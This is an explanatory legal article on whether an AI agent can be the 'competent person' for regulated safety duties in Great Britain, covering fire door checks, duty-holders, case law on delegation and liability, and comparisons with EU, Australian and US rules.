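# Who is the competent person when an AI agent carries out regulated safety duties

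## The people safety law holds answerable and the work agents now do

Safety law in Great Britain places duties on employers, landlords and building owners, and makes them answer, often in the criminal courts, for fire precautions, electrical checks, lift inspections and much else. For many of these tasks the duty-holder also needs a "competent person": someone with enough training, experience and knowledge to do the work or advise on it. Software companies now sell AI agents that take over parts of the same work. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions towards a goal, such as booking an inspection or closing a work order, without a person approving each step. (In property management an "agent" usually means a firm that runs a building for its owner. Here it means the software.)

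### A fire door check in a block of flats

A hypothetical company owns and lets a six-storey block in England, with its top storey 15 metres above the ground. Regulation 10 of *The Fire Safety (England) Regulations 2022*, in force since January 2023, requires the company to check the fire doors in the communal areas at least every three months, because the building is above 11 metres. The company must also use "best endeavours" to check the entrance door of each flat at least every twelve months, and keep a record of its attempts, including any when a resident would not let anyone in.

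The company buys an AI agent, which books the rounds into the caretaker's diary and messages residents to arrange access. The caretaker walks the building and photographs each door. The agent reads the photographs, marks the doors as passed and closes the jobs, and nobody else looks at the photographs.

One door has a broken self-closer, the device that pulls a door shut after someone goes through. The door looks sound in the photograph, so the company now holds a pass for it, although nobody tested it. The self-closer is the one component that regulation 10 singles out for every check. Ministers made the Regulations after the public inquiry into the Grenfell Tower fire, which had stressed that flat entrance doors must close by themselves. The Secretary of State's fire door guidance, *Fire Safety (England) Regulations 2022* (2023), revised in August 2025, describes testing the self-closer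 by opening the door fully and letting go, then opening it to around 15 degrees and letting go. The door should shut completely into its frame both times, which a still photograph cannot show.

People in the office might say that the company, the caretaker or whoever signed off the round was responsible for the door, and each answer picks out a different role. The company owes the duty, so the law can punish it if the check does not happen. The caretaker did the task, or part of it. Whoever signed off the round vouched to others that the door works. In a small firm one person may fill all three roles, and people have little reason to distinguish them in everyday speech. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Great Britain's workplace safety regulator, accepts in *A competent person* (2021) that an employer can personally provide the firm's competent help.

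An agent separates the roles. Someone still has to push the door, but software can do much of the rest of the task, including booking visits, chasing residents, sorting photographs and filling in records. The fire door guidance itself suggests using electronic means to plan and record checks. It doesn't call for a specialist either, since caretakers, managing agents, housing officers and maintenance staff should be able to do the checks without tools, given suitable instruction.

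Marking the door as passed is harder to classify. The agent fills in this field as it does any other, but a fire risk assessor or fire officer who later reads the record may take the entry as someone's assurance that the door closes. Whether anyone has given that assurance is a legal question, though the duty stays with the company.

### What vendors sell in 2026

By the vendors' own descriptions, products already on the market do much of what the invented case describes. Fixflo, a property maintenance software company, offers an assistant called Aidenn Compliance. Nettle (2026) writes in *Aidenn Compliance multi documents resource hub*, a post on the company's site, that the assistant takes minutes to process the remedial actions in documents such as fire risk assessments. A property manager would otherwise read the PDFs and type out work orders by hand. In January 2026 Fixflo listed fire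 door inspections, both flat and communal, as in development. DoorTRACE advertises automatic scheduling of the regulation 10 checks for every building above 11 metres and a log of every attempt to access a flat.

Other vendors claim to handle the photographs. DoorLoop says its tool organises inspection photos and notes, generates the report and turns the findings into multiple work orders at once. Rental Housing Journal's *Can AI Help Property Managers with Inspection Reports?* repeats the company's claim that the tool also flags potential issues. DoorLoop calls the finished reports "compliant", which is a claim about the result as well as the task. Fieldproxy says its *Property Inspection Vision Agent* detects damage and wear in photographs, though a human inspector still walks round and takes them. The company also sells *Fire Alarm Inspection Audit* to automate scheduling and paperwork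 under NFPA 72, the American fire alarm code.

Some in the trade are more cautious. In *AI and building compliance*, Hamilton (2026) says AI can track certificate renewals and catch missing documents, but insists that humans must make the final judgement. Hamilton runs marketing for a compliance firm and recommends a platform in the same article, so this is also a commercial opinion.

There is less evidence from outside the trade. HSE gathered about 250 cases of AI in the industries it regulates, including advanced inspection, decision support for maintenance and risk assessment, according to Safety+Health's *British agency report looks at AI in safety and health*. The law firm Burges Salmon points out that the survey responses were self-reported and that the total includes potential uses as well as current ones. The total also doesn't measure how well any of these uses work.

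### The legal vocabulary

HSE describes a duty-holder as the person or organisation that creates the risk and is legally responsible for controlling it. This definition suits a factory better than a landlord, because fire safety law places duties on whoever controls the premises, even if someone else created the danger. A more useful definition here is any person or organisation that has an obligation under safety law and is punished for breaching it. The company that must check its communal fire doors every three months is a duty-holder. It commits an offence if it fails to check them and the failure puts someone at risk of death or serious injury in a fire.

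The responsible person is the duty-holder under the fire safety law of England and Wales. Under Article 3 of *The Regulatory Reform (Fire Safety) Order 2005*, this is the employer in any workplace that is to some extent under the employer's control. In other premises, it is whoever controls them in connection with a business or other undertaking, or the owner if no one does. A retailer, for example, is the responsible person for a shop that it staffs and runs. The company with the six-storey block is the responsible person whether the stairs and corridors count as the caretaker's workplace or as premises it controls for its lettings business.

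Taller residential buildings also have an accountable person. The government's *Building safety guides for accountable persons* defines a higher-risk building in England as one with at least two residential units that is at least seven storeys or 18 metres high. Under section 72 of the *Building Safety Act 2022*, a person is accountable for such a building if they hold the legal estate in some of the common parts, or if they must repair those parts but own none of the building. A management company that must repair the stairwells of a ten-storey block under the leases can therefore be an accountable person even if it owns nothing in the block. If the earlier invented block were one storey taller, its owner would come under this regime too, in addition to having its existing fire safety duties.

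In HSE's general description, a competent person has enough training and experience or knowledge, along with other qualities, to help the duty-holder properly. Particular regulations have their own wording. How much training, experience or knowledge is enough depends on the job. Under the fire door guidance, for example, an instructed caretaker can check a door, but a competent contractor must carry out any repair or replacement the check shows is needed.

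Many duties extend only as far as is "reasonably practicable". The Court of Appeal explained the phrase in *Edwards v National Coal Board* in 1949, and HSE's staff guide, *ALARP "at a glance"*, still relies on that judgment. The duty-holder weighs the risk against the money, time and trouble of averting it, and may leave out a precaution only if it can show that these are grossly disproportionate to the risk. HSE gives two extreme examples: spending £1 million to spare five staff bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending the same sum to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is plainly not. The test deliberately favours safety, so the law may require a precaution even when the money, time and trouble outweigh the benefit.

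In applying this test, HSE expects duty-holders to follow recognised good practice where it exists, or to demonstrate that another method controls the risk at least as well. If a new technology has no good practice of its own, the duty-holder follows existing practice as far as it applies and then considers what more it could do. Either way, a landlord who relies on the test to replace a caretaker's check with an agent needs evidence that the agent catches what the caretaker would have caught, not just that it saves staff time.

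Some duties are not qualified by the words "so far as is reasonably practicable". Regulation 10, for example, requires the responsible person to check communal fire doors every three months, and the cost of sending someone does not excuse a missed check. For flat entrance doors, the responsible person must use best endeavours, because the landlord cannot simply enter the flats.

### Rules that set a goal and rules that name who must act

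Section 2 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* requires every employer to ensure the health, safety and welfare of its employees at work, so far as is reasonably practicable. Section 3 extends similar protection to other people whom the business may affect. These goal-setting rules specify what the employer must achieve but not how, and HSE argues that this freedom gives innovators room to work. An employer may use an agent to meet such a goal, and the legal question will be whether the arrangement controls the risk well enough.

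Gas safety law instead requires an engineer on the Gas Safe Register to carry out the annual check of a rented home's gas appliances and flues. The landlord cannot use an equally skilled person who is not on the register, and unregistered gas work is an offence however well the fitter does it. According to HSE figures, the courts convicted seventeen people of illegal gas work in one 18-month period, including a fraudster who had faked the Gas Safe logo. Proof that an AI agent is more accurate than the average engineer would therefore not help the landlord. HSE explains that Parliament and ministers depart from goal-setting mainly where poor control could expose people to higher risks, and that some activities need HSE's consent before they start.

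Many rules fall between the two. Regulation 10 is fairly prescriptive in fixing the interval and the component to test, but it lets the responsible person choose who does the checking. Before bringing in an agent, a landlord therefore has to check both how much of the method each rule fixes and whether it limits who may carry the method out.

### Where the competent person comes from

Even within the goal-setting system, Regulation 7 of *The Management of Health and Safety at Work Regulations 1999* requires nearly every employer in Great Britain to appoint one or more competent persons to assist with health and safety. The requirement comes from the European Union's Framework Directive 89/391, which the United Kingdom had to implement as a member state. The British regulations remained in force after the country left the EU.

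Under Article 7 of the *Council Directive of 12 June 1989 on the introduction of measures* (1989, consolidated text on EUR-Lex), an employer must first designate one or more of its own workers to handle protection against occupational risks. If the business lacks competent staff, it must enlist competent services or people from outside. The workers must have the necessary capabilities, means and time, and there must be enough people for the size of the business and its hazards. A member state may let a competent employer in a suitable kind of business take on the job personally. HSE similarly advises British employers to look inside the organisation first and to consult the safety representatives in good time.

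Under Article 5 of the Directive, the employer must ensure the safety and health of workers in every aspect related to the work, and enlisting outside help "shall not discharge him from his responsibilities". The Directive thus separates owing the duty from doing the task, a distinction that predates commercial AI agents by decades. Article 6 obliges employers to consult workers or their representatives about the safety consequences of introducing new technology, and under Article 12 workers must receive training when it is introduced. An EU employer that hands its inspection rounds to an AI agent would be wise to treat both articles as applying.

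### HSE's statement on AI

On a page dated 31 December 2025, HSE set out how it regulates AI. Most of the legislation it enforces arises from the 1974 Act, and because that law sets goals, HSE considers it "applicable regardless of the technology being used". Employers must carry out a risk assessment for any use of AI that affects health and safety at work, and put controls in place to reduce the risk so far as is reasonably practicable. HSE includes cyber security threats in this. It wants AI risk eventually to become routine for businesses, managed like any other risk.

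The statement covers workplaces where HSE is the enforcing authority. In an ordinary block of flats, fire and rescue authorities enforce the fire door rules, so the relevant law for the landlord with the broken self-closer is the 2005 Order. The result is probably similar. Under Article 9, the responsible person must carry out a fire risk assessment and review it after a significant change in technical and organisational measures or in the organisation of the work. Moving the pass-or-fail decision from a caretaker to an agent looks like such a change, although the Order does not expressly cover it.

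HSE's reasoning relies on the law being goal-setting, so it does not carry over to a rule that names who must act. HSE does not say whether AI can be a competent person, either in the statement or in a later version. A duty-holder who wants to appoint an agent as its competent person therefore has to work from the wording of the individual regulations. In the later version, HSE plans new guidance for 2026/27 on how health and safety regulation applies to AI. It also plans research on how cognitive offloading, the habit of leaving mental work to a machine, affects human performance in major hazard industries.

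## Who owes the duty and what delegation changes

An employer or landlord in Great Britain can delegate a safety task but keeps the criminal-law duty behind it. Civil law is less strict, and in some compensation claims an occupier who took care to choose a competent contractor is not liable for the contractor's mistake. Anyone buying an AI agent therefore has to know which duties the business owes before working out what it can pass to a supplier.

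### Finding the duty-holder

The particular rule comes first because it often names its own duty-holder, as regulation 10 does for fire doors. The *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* then adds general duties. An employer owes these to its employees under section 2 and, under section 3, to anyone else whom its "undertaking" (the business or other activity it carries on) may put at risk. Section 4 applies to whoever has any degree of control over non-domestic premises where other people's staff work, which can include the shared parts of a block of flats. In *Westminster City Council v Select Management* (1985), the Court of Appeal applied section 4 to the lifts and electrical installations of a residential block because engineers came to work on them.

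If the company with the six-storey block employs its caretaker, it owes duties in all three capacities: to the caretaker as employer, to the residents through its lettings business, and to a visiting lift engineer as controller of the lift. A managing firm it hires will also have duties, because section 4 treats people as having control of whatever their contract obliges them to maintain or repair. The contract does not by itself remove the company's own duties.

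An AI agent cannot hold any of these positions, because it is not a legal person and so cannot employ anyone or run a business. Its supplier can hold them. A supplier that contracts to maintain an alarm system, rather than just licensing software that schedules the maintenance, may come under section 4 alongside its customer.

### What each side has to prove

Breaching section 2 or section 3 is a crime under section 33. The prosecution must normally prove every part of a criminal charge, but under section 40 "it shall be for the accused to prove" that doing more was not reasonably practicable. HSE's *Proving the offence*, a guide for its enforcement staff, explains that the accused must prove this on the balance of probabilities, the standard in civil claims. The Court of Appeal upheld the reversed burden of proof in 2002 as justified, necessary and proportionate.

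The minister Harold Walker defended it in a written answer in Hansard (1975), saying that defendants would already have considered which precautions were practicable as part of their duty. A landlord who bought an AI agent without considering this will have little evidence to put before a jury.

The prosecution has to prove only that the employer did not achieve the result the Act requires. It does not have to identify what the employer did wrong. The House of Lords held this in *R v Chargot* (2008), where a worker had died while driving a dumper truck and nobody could establish exactly how.

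The Court of Appeal applied this in *EGS Ltd, R. v* (2009). A nine-year-old boy had reached through a gap beside an electric gate and pressed the exit button, and the opening gate crushed him. The trial judge stopped the section 3 charge against the firm that had fitted the electrical components, partly because he thought the risk unforeseeable. The appeal judges let the case resume. The prosecution had to prove a risk that was more than trivial or fanciful, but not that the firm caused the accident.

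In the joined Tangerine and Veolia appeals of 2011, the court softened its position on foreseeability. It accepted that the foreseeability of danger is relevant to whether a risk existed, though the prosecution need not show that the particular accident was foreseeable. Local Government Lawyer's *Controlled risks* connects this change to a Supreme Court decision on older factory legislation.

These rules matter for AI because engineers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. The prosecution can prove that people depended on a broken alarm without explaining why an AI agent passed it as working. An explanation would be more useful to the employer, which must show that it could not reasonably have done more to prevent the error.

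Prosecutors still use both sections against large companies. Tata Steel pleaded guilty to breaching them after a contractor was crushed by moving machinery at Port Talbot, and in July 2025 the court fined it £1.5 million, according to the law firm Shepherd and Wedderburn.

### When somebody else made the mistake

Companies have often argued that someone they had reasonably trusted was at fault. British Steel hired two men on a labour-only basis to move a heavy steel platform, under the supervision of one of its own engineers. The platform fell and killed one of the two men. The company said its "directing mind", the senior people who count as the company in law, had taken care to delegate the job to a competent person.

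The Court of Appeal rejected this in *Regina v British Steel Plc* in December 1994. Lord Justice Steyn said it would "drive a juggernaut through the legislative scheme" if companies could escape liability whenever someone below that level caused the harm. Careful delegation by senior management was not enough, but British Steel could still try to prove that no further precaution was reasonably practicable.

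In June 1990, a small specialist firm was repairing the lining of a tank at Associated Octel's chemical plant in Ellesmere Port. One of the firm's workers was cleaning the lining with acetone from an old paint bucket when his light bulb broke. The vapour ignited and badly burned him. Octel argued that the whole repair was the contractor's undertaking and fell outside its own business.

The House of Lords upheld the conviction in *Regina v Associated Octel Ltd* in 1996, holding that a company's undertaking can include having contractors maintain its plant. It rejected the reasoning of *RMC Roadstone Products Ltd v Jester*, a 1994 decision that a business had no section 3 duty over work it left a contractor to do as the contractor thought fit. A landlord therefore does not avoid the section 3 duty by letting an AI supplier decide how to do the work.

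The passage in Octel's case most useful to employers comes from the Court of Appeal, which observed that a business often hires an expert because it lacks the expert's skill, and so "may be entitled to rely on the contractor". In the House of Lords, Lord Hoffmann agreed that reasonable practicability may limit how far an employer can supervise a specialist. He also said the employer must take reasonably practicable steps against risks from inadequate arrangements with the contractor. Octel ran a permit-to-work system and supplied the contractor's protective equipment, so it had considerable influence over how the job was done.

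In *R v Gateway Foodmarkets*, also decided in 1996, a duty manager at a supermarket fell to his death through an open trapdoor in the lift control room. He had gone there to free a jammed electrical contact by hand, a practice the store had adopted without head office's knowledge. The Court of Appeal held Gateway liable for the failure of its store management. On the court's reading of the Act, the test was whether the company, or anyone acting on its behalf, had taken all reasonable precautions. The court left open whether a company is liable when only a junior employee is careless.

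The court answered that in *Nelson Group Services, R v* (1998). Nelson employed between 800 and 900 gas fitters. One of them disconnected a dangerous gas fire in a Swindon house and left the pipe uncapped, although he had the training, instructions and equipment to do the job safely. The trial judge's directions meant that the jury had to convict the company if it found that the fitter had left the pipe open. The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction, because an employee's carelessness does not by itself prevent the employer from proving that it did everything reasonably practicable. The employer has to show that the worker had the right skill and instruction, a safe system to follow, adequate supervision and safe equipment. On the same day the court upheld Nelson's conviction over a leaking cooker connection in Petersfield, where the judge had properly asked the jury to decide whether the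 company had done everything reasonably practicable.

Regulation 21 of *The Management of Health and Safety at Work Regulations 1999* denies an employer any defence based on the "act or default" of an employee or of a competent person appointed under regulation 7. *Health and Safety at Work Act*, the law firm CMS's account of the next case, describes the regulation as partly an attempt to reverse *Nelson* and says most commentators thought it had succeeded.

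In the next case, *R v HTM* (2006), two employees of a traffic management company died when equipment they were moving touched overhead power cables. HTM wanted to call evidence that it had trained and instructed them, and that it could not have foreseen what they did. The Court of Appeal allowed the evidence. It reasoned that "so far as is reasonably practicable" defines how far the duty extends, so an employer who relies on those words is not raising a "defence" that regulation 21 could remove. The House of Lords declined to hear HSE's appeal.

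The distinction is subtle, and Lord Hope blurred it two years later in *Chargot* by referring to "the defence which section 40 provides". HSE still presents *HTM* as the law in its guide. CMS expected the decision to change few outcomes, since HSE can usually show that management failings came before the employee's mistake.

*Nelson* gives an employer weaker support when an AI agent, rather than a fitter, made the error. The Court of Appeal thought the public had enough protection without convicting the employer for one fitter's lapse, partly because the fitter could be prosecuted personally, and an AI agent cannot be. The court was also discussing an isolated act of negligence, whereas software that misreads one alarm panel will probably misread every similar panel in the portfolio. A repeated error looks more like a bad system of work, which is the employer's own failing.

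### Why software offers nobody else to blame

For some offences outside the 1974 Act, a business can defend itself by blaming another person. The best-known example is *Tesco Supermarkets v Nattrass* (1971). A Tesco store had advertised washing powder at a reduced price but ran out of the cheaper packs and put full-price ones on the shelf. The Trade Descriptions Act 1968 gave Tesco a defence if the offence was due to the "act or default of another person" and Tesco had taken all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence. The House of Lords accepted the defence, holding that the store manager counted as another person because he was too junior to embody the company.

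Sections 2 and 3 of the 1974 Act contain no such defence, and the Court of Appeal refused in *British Steel* to apply that reasoning. Even under a statute worded like the one in *Tesco*, a company that had replaced its store manager with software would find the defence harder to use, because the program is not a person. The company would have to trace the error to a person, such as the supplier or an employee who set the program up wrongly, and still prove its own diligence.

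Some safety laws allow a due-diligence defence. Regulation 21 of *The Control of Substances Hazardous to Health Regulations 2002* protects anyone who took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence, subject to the 1999 bar on blaming employees and appointed competent persons. Suppose an agent fails to book the examination of a workshop's fume extraction. On its wording, the bar does not cover errors by software or an outside supplier, so the employer could cite the error in its defence. It would still have to prove that it took every reasonable precaution, and if an employee had ignored the agent's warnings, the bar would apply to the employee's failure.

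Under the 1974 Act, the duty-holder must defend its own conduct, and the list in *Nelson* adapts fairly well to an AI agent. Instead of the fitter's training, the employer would show evidence that the system performs this task reliably in buildings like its own. The safe system of work would be a set of rules on which jobs the agent may close and which it must pass to a person. For supervision, somebody competent would check a share of the results and be able to stop the agent. Maintenance of equipment would also include testing software updates.

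*HTM* also allows evidence about how likely the failure was. This is of limited help to an employer, because AI models are well known to sometimes give confident wrong answers.

Pinsent Masons lawyers Laura White and Sasha Jackson take a similar view in the British Safety Council's *The impact of AI on health and safety prosecutions and sentencing*. They write that if a risk was foreseeable, an AI system's failure to identify it is unlikely to be a defence, though it might help explain the employer's approach and reduce the sentence. They add that ignoring a warning from such a system could increase the sentence, much as ignoring employees' concerns does. An agent's log of its warnings may therefore be used as evidence against its owner.

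### Compensation and the competent contractor

Section 47 of the 1974 Act prevents an injured person from suing for breach of section 2 or 3, so most claims rely on negligence or on occupiers' duties. Some of these duties are non-delegable, which means a business can have someone else perform them but remains liable if that person is negligent in doing so.

The leading employment case is *Wilsons and Clyde Coal v English* (1937). Haulage machinery crushed a miner leaving the pit at the end of a shift. The owners had left technical management to a qualified manager, and mining legislation barred them from doing it themselves unless they were qualified. The House of Lords still held them responsible for the unsafe system. A legal requirement to use a competent person therefore did not transfer the employer's duty to that person.

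*Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013) extended the idea to a school. A ten-year-old suffered serious brain injury during a swimming lesson that the council had arranged through an outside provider. The Supreme Court held that the council could owe a non-delegable duty. Lord Sumption said such a duty arises when the claimant is vulnerable or dependent, is already in the defendant's care, and has no control over how the defendant performs its obligations. The defendant must also have handed a core part of that care to a third party, who then performed it negligently. A care home that lets an agent run its night-time checks on residents fits most of this description. The negligence requirement is harder to apply because software cannot be negligent, so a claimant would have to show carelessness by the supplier or the home.

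In *Pafburn v The Owners – Strata Plan No 84674* (2024), the owners of a Sydney apartment building sued its developer and builder over defects. The defendants wanted to limit their liability to their own share of the blame, leaving the owners to recover the rest from other firms that had worked on the building. A New South Wales statute imposed the duty of care and made it non-delegable. The High Court of Australia held, by four judges to three, that the developer and builder were liable for the whole loss. The ruling depends on that statute and does not bind English courts, but it shows how a non-delegable duty can spare a claimant from having to pursue every subcontractor or software supplier separately.

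English law has taken the opposite approach to claims by visitors to a building. In *Haseldine v Daw* (1941), a lift in a block of flats fell with a visitor inside after engineers had repaired it carelessly. The Court of Appeal held the engineers liable but not the landlord, because the landlord knew nothing about lifts and had hired a competent firm to maintain this one. *Woodward v Mayor of Hastings* limited this defence a few years later. A schoolboy slipped on a step that a cleaner had left icy after brushing off the snow, and the defendants could not avoid liability by relying on the cleaner, since anyone can see whether a step is icy.

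In England and Wales, section 2(4)(b) of the Occupiers' Liability Act 1957 now protects an occupier when an independent contractor's faulty construction, maintenance or repair injures a visitor. The protection applies only if the occupier acted reasonably in giving the work to a contractor and took whatever steps it reasonably should have to satisfy itself that the contractor was competent and had done the work properly.

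An AI supplier might count as such a contractor if it takes on the maintenance and its own engineers are responsible for the result. A supplier that only licenses software provides a tool, which the customer uses to do the work. Even hiring a full-service supplier would not fully protect the occupier. A landlord may be unable to judge a lift repair or a machine-learning model but can tell whether an alarm rang or a door closed, and *Woodward* suggests that courts will expect someone to check.

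Employers have even less scope to avoid liability when their own staff sue. In *Davie v New Merton Board Mills* (1959), the House of Lords excused an employer that had bought a defective tool from a reputable supplier. Parliament reversed that result with the Employer's Liability (Defective Equipment) Act 1969, which treats the employer as negligent too when a third party's fault makes equipment defective and the defect injures an employee. Whether software on its own counts as "equipment" is uncertain, but an alarm panel with built-in software probably does.

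### Australia's rule on transferring duties

Section 14 of the New South Wales Work Health and Safety Act 2011 states the position more directly than the British Act: "A duty cannot be transferred to another person." Most other Australian jurisdictions have the same provision. The main duty falls on a "person conducting a business or undertaking", a wider category than employer, and two businesses can owe the same duty at once.

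In 2026 New South Wales added express duties about software. SafeWork NSW's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Act 2026 (Amendment Act)* defines a "digital work system" as an algorithm, artificial intelligence, automation or online platform. A business must ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that its use of such systems does not put workers' health and safety at risk. A new section 21A applies the same standard to systems that allocate work, so it would cover an agent that schedules a caretaker's inspection rounds. According to LSJ's *New WHS duties for digital work systems in NSW*, the risks a business must address include excessive workloads and surveillance, and compliance is likely to depend partly on whether the business can explain how the system allocates work.

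The Act received assent on 18 February 2026, but as of April only provisions connected with official guidelines had commenced. Its new duties protect workers, so a tenant harmed by a missed inspection would have to rely on the older general duties. The Act adds little to section 14 on delegation, but it makes it harder for a business to argue that someone else was responsible for the software.

### An alarm wrongly marked as tested

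Suppose a main contractor is building a block of flats in England that nobody occupies yet. An AI agent manages the weekly test of the temporary fire alarm. One week nobody presses the test point, and the agent mistakes a signal that the panel is switched on for a completed test. The sounder on the fourth floor has failed. When a fire starts, a labourer employed by the contractor and a self-employed plasterer get out late, with burns.

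HSE enforces fire safety on a site like this, so it can use the 1974 Act. In an occupied block the 2005 Order would normally apply instead, with its own offences and defences.

HSE would charge the contractor under section 2 for the labourer and section 3 for the plasterer. It would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the contractor was an employer, that both people faced a real risk to their safety, and that the plasterer's risk came from how the contractor ran the site. The silent sounder and the injuries would provide most of that proof. HSE would not have to show why the agent misread the signal, or that a working alarm would have prevented any of the injuries. It could prosecute even if there had been no fire, but it would then need more evidence of the risk.

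The contractor would have to prove, on the balance of probabilities, that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. It would probably fail on these facts. Pressing a test point and listening for the sounders takes a few minutes a week, which is nowhere near grossly disproportionate to the risk of people missing a fire alarm. HSE advises prosecutors to present evidence of such precautions as part of their own case rather than wait for the defence to raise the point.

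The contractor's position improves if a trained worker was assigned to press the test point and walk the floors, supervisors made spot checks, and the agent only filed the results. If the worker lied to the agent about the fourth floor, the contractor could rely on *Nelson* and *HTM* to argue that it had done everything reasonable. If the cause was a faulty update from the supplier, the jury would have to consider whether the contractor could reasonably have tested updates first or made the agent refer unclear signals to a person.

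If the labourer sued, the contractor could not defend itself simply by proving it had chosen a reputable supplier, because an employer's duty to provide a safe system of work is personal to it. The plasterer would probably sue as a visitor to the site. The contractor might then invoke section 2(4)(b), but it would have to explain why nobody on site listened for the alarm.

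## Whether software can be appointed as the competent person

An employer in Great Britain probably cannot appoint an AI agent as its competent person. Regulation 7 of *The Management of Health and Safety at Work Regulations 1999* requires a "person", and in law that word covers human beings and companies but not software. HSE has not ruled on the question, and no court appears to have decided it. The employer's competent person may still use an agent, so most arguments will be about how much judgement that person has left to the agent.

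### The duties around the appointment

Under regulation 7(1), competent persons help the employer comply with safety law. They might advise on a risk assessment or plan how to keep forklifts away from pickers in a warehouse. Employers have long got some of this help from handbooks and gas detectors, and they can get it from software too. But an employer can appoint the agent as its sole competent person only if the agent also meets the rest of the regulation.

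The regulation does not define "appoint". For mines, *The Mines Regulations 2014* define it as appointing in writing, with a summary of the person's duties and authority. An employer could write such a summary for an agent, and the instructions and permissions in its settings already come close to one. But an appointee can normally also accept the post, or refuse it because the employer offers too little time to do it properly.

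The employer must ensure that the competent persons have adequate time and means, given the size of the business, its risks and where those risks lie. Time is the easiest requirement for software to meet, because an agent can work all night on every site at once. Its means may be much more limited, because it depends on cameras, sensors or staff to know what is happening in the workplace. An agent that sees only the photographs supervisors choose to upload is in much the same position as a consultant whom the employer never allows to inspect the site.

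The employer must also tell an outside competent person about anything it knows or suspects could affect anyone's health and safety, and give them details of any temporary or agency workers. Connecting an agent to the accident book and the staff rota would provide some of this information, but not what a shift manager knows about the loading bay and has never written down.

Even if a court accepted that an agent could be a competent person, paragraph 8 would limit when an employer could appoint one. It requires an employer with a competent person on its staff to appoint that person in preference to one outside its employment. Software has no contract of employment, so an agent would always rank behind a competent employee, such as the company's safety manager, however well the agent had done in a trial.

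Sole traders and partnerships can claim an exemption only if the trader, or at least one partner, is personally competent. A café owner who employs staff but knows little about safety would struggle to qualify by buying an AI agent, however much safety information it can provide.

### Training, experience, knowledge and "other qualities"

Under paragraph 5, a person is competent if they have "sufficient training and experience or knowledge and other qualities" to assist properly. This could mean that a person qualifies either through training and experience or through knowledge and other qualities. It could also mean that everyone needs training and other qualities, plus either experience or knowledge. On both readings, someone with enough knowledge can qualify without experience.

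This helps the case for software, because software is strongest on knowledge. An agent can hold the regulations, the guidance and the manufacturer's manual for every machine in the building, and an employer can test how accurately it applies them. "Training" fits less well, because a trainee safety adviser takes a course and practises under supervision, while a developer trains a model by having it process large amounts of data. An employer would learn more by measuring how often the agent misses a cracked rung than by deciding whether processing a million photographs of damaged ladders counts as "experience", which is mostly a dispute about words.

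The "other qualities" are the hardest part to measure. EEMUA, an association of companies that use industrial equipment, lists some for engineering work, including communicating well with colleagues and supervisors, and appreciating one's own limitations and being willing to point them out. An agent can communicate, and its owner can set it to refer doubtful cases to a person, but it also has to recognise which cases are doubtful. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the body that reviews the law of England and Wales, warns that AI systems produce false answers that often look highly credible. An adviser who was wrong just as often but hesitated over doubtful cases would be safer to rely on.

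An agent might satisfy much of paragraph 5 for a narrow task, but an agent that can spot missing machine guards may be of no use in planning a demolition.

### Why authority is harder to give to software

Under 29 CFR 1926.32(f), a US federal construction regulation, a competent person must be "capable of identifying existing and predictable hazards" that endanger employees, and must also have "authorization to take prompt corrective measures to eliminate them". The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator, uses the term in many of its standards. According to its overview page, *Competent Person*, some of these standards add further requirements.

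OSHA (1992) explained in a letter to a Nevada management company how the two parts work together. For excavations, a competent person must have specific training in soil analysis, systems that prevent trench collapse, and the excavation standard. The letter contrasts this person with a "qualified" person or engineer, who may have more technical expertise but no authority to correct a hazard. The North Carolina Department of Labor's *competent person* page gives the federal definition of "qualified", which depends on a degree, professional standing or extensive experience. An expert soil engineer who can only send reports to head office is therefore not the competent person for the trench, and neither is an AI agent that can only send alerts, even if it is better than the engineer at reading cracks in the trench wall.

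An employer can test an agent's knowledge by showing it a thousand trench walls and counting its mistakes, but the agent's authority depends on how other people behave. The crew has to climb out of the trench when told, and the site manager has to accept losing an afternoon's work. Even if the employer requires everyone to obey the agent's alarm, a foreman will have to enforce that rule. If the foreman can cancel the alarm, the foreman has the authority.

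An employer can give an AI agent some authority to correct hazards, such as permission to cut the power to a machine, cancel a work permit or order trench supports up to a spending limit. These permissions deal with the hazards that someone anticipated when setting them up. But the American definition covers existing and predictable hazards in the surroundings generally, and many of those need someone to improvise, for example by moving a heap of soil back from the edge or sending a lorry round the other way. If nobody on site can overrule the agent, there is also nobody in the post to answer for it when the agent gives a dangerous order or fails to give a necessary one.

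Regulation 7 does not expressly require the competent person to have authority, though an adviser whom everyone ignores hardly has adequate "means". Under British guidance on lifting equipment, as quoted in Hoist Magazine, the competent person does need "genuine authority and independence" so that recommendations come "without fear or favour". An agent does not fear dismissal, but the customer or the supplier usually controls its settings, and either could make it more lenient after a run of expensive failures. A human examiner under the same pressure could object or resign.

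### What the law means by a "person"

Under the Interpretation Act 1978, "person" in British legislation, including regulations, also covers companies and other bodies of persons unless the context shows otherwise. An employer can therefore appoint a safety consultancy under regulation 7 as well as an individual consultant. The regulation uses the narrower word "individuals" when it deals with partners, and British mining law once required the manager of every mine to be "an individual".

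A company can act only through others, and under safety law those others are normally its staff. Operations Engineer's *The case of Mr S* (2011) quotes the definition in the Pressure Systems Safety Regulations 2000, which allows a corporate body to be the competent person and to perform its functions "through his employees". HSE's code of practice for those Regulations describes such an organisation as having staff with practical and theoretical knowledge of the relevant systems.

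An employer could also bring in an agent by appointing the company that supplies it. The company is undoubtedly a legal person, and it can probably be a competent one if it employs experienced safety advisers who direct the agent and correct its advice. This is much more doubtful for a start-up that employs only programmers and whose agent produces all the safety advice. The start-up could argue that regulation 7 does not mention acting through employees, and that a company's knowledge may be held in its databases as well as by its staff. An employer who relied on that argument would be taking a considerable risk, because "training and experience" most naturally describe the people the company sends.

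An AI agent has no legal personality, which is the capacity to hold rights and duties in one's own name. The Law Commission points out that nobody can therefore sue or prosecute an AI system. But legal systems can grant personality to things other than people, and have granted it to temples in India and a river in New Zealand, among others. In 2017 the European Parliament raised the possibility of a new legal category for robots. A group of experts replied in an open letter that this would be ethically and legally inappropriate, and the Parliament took it no further.

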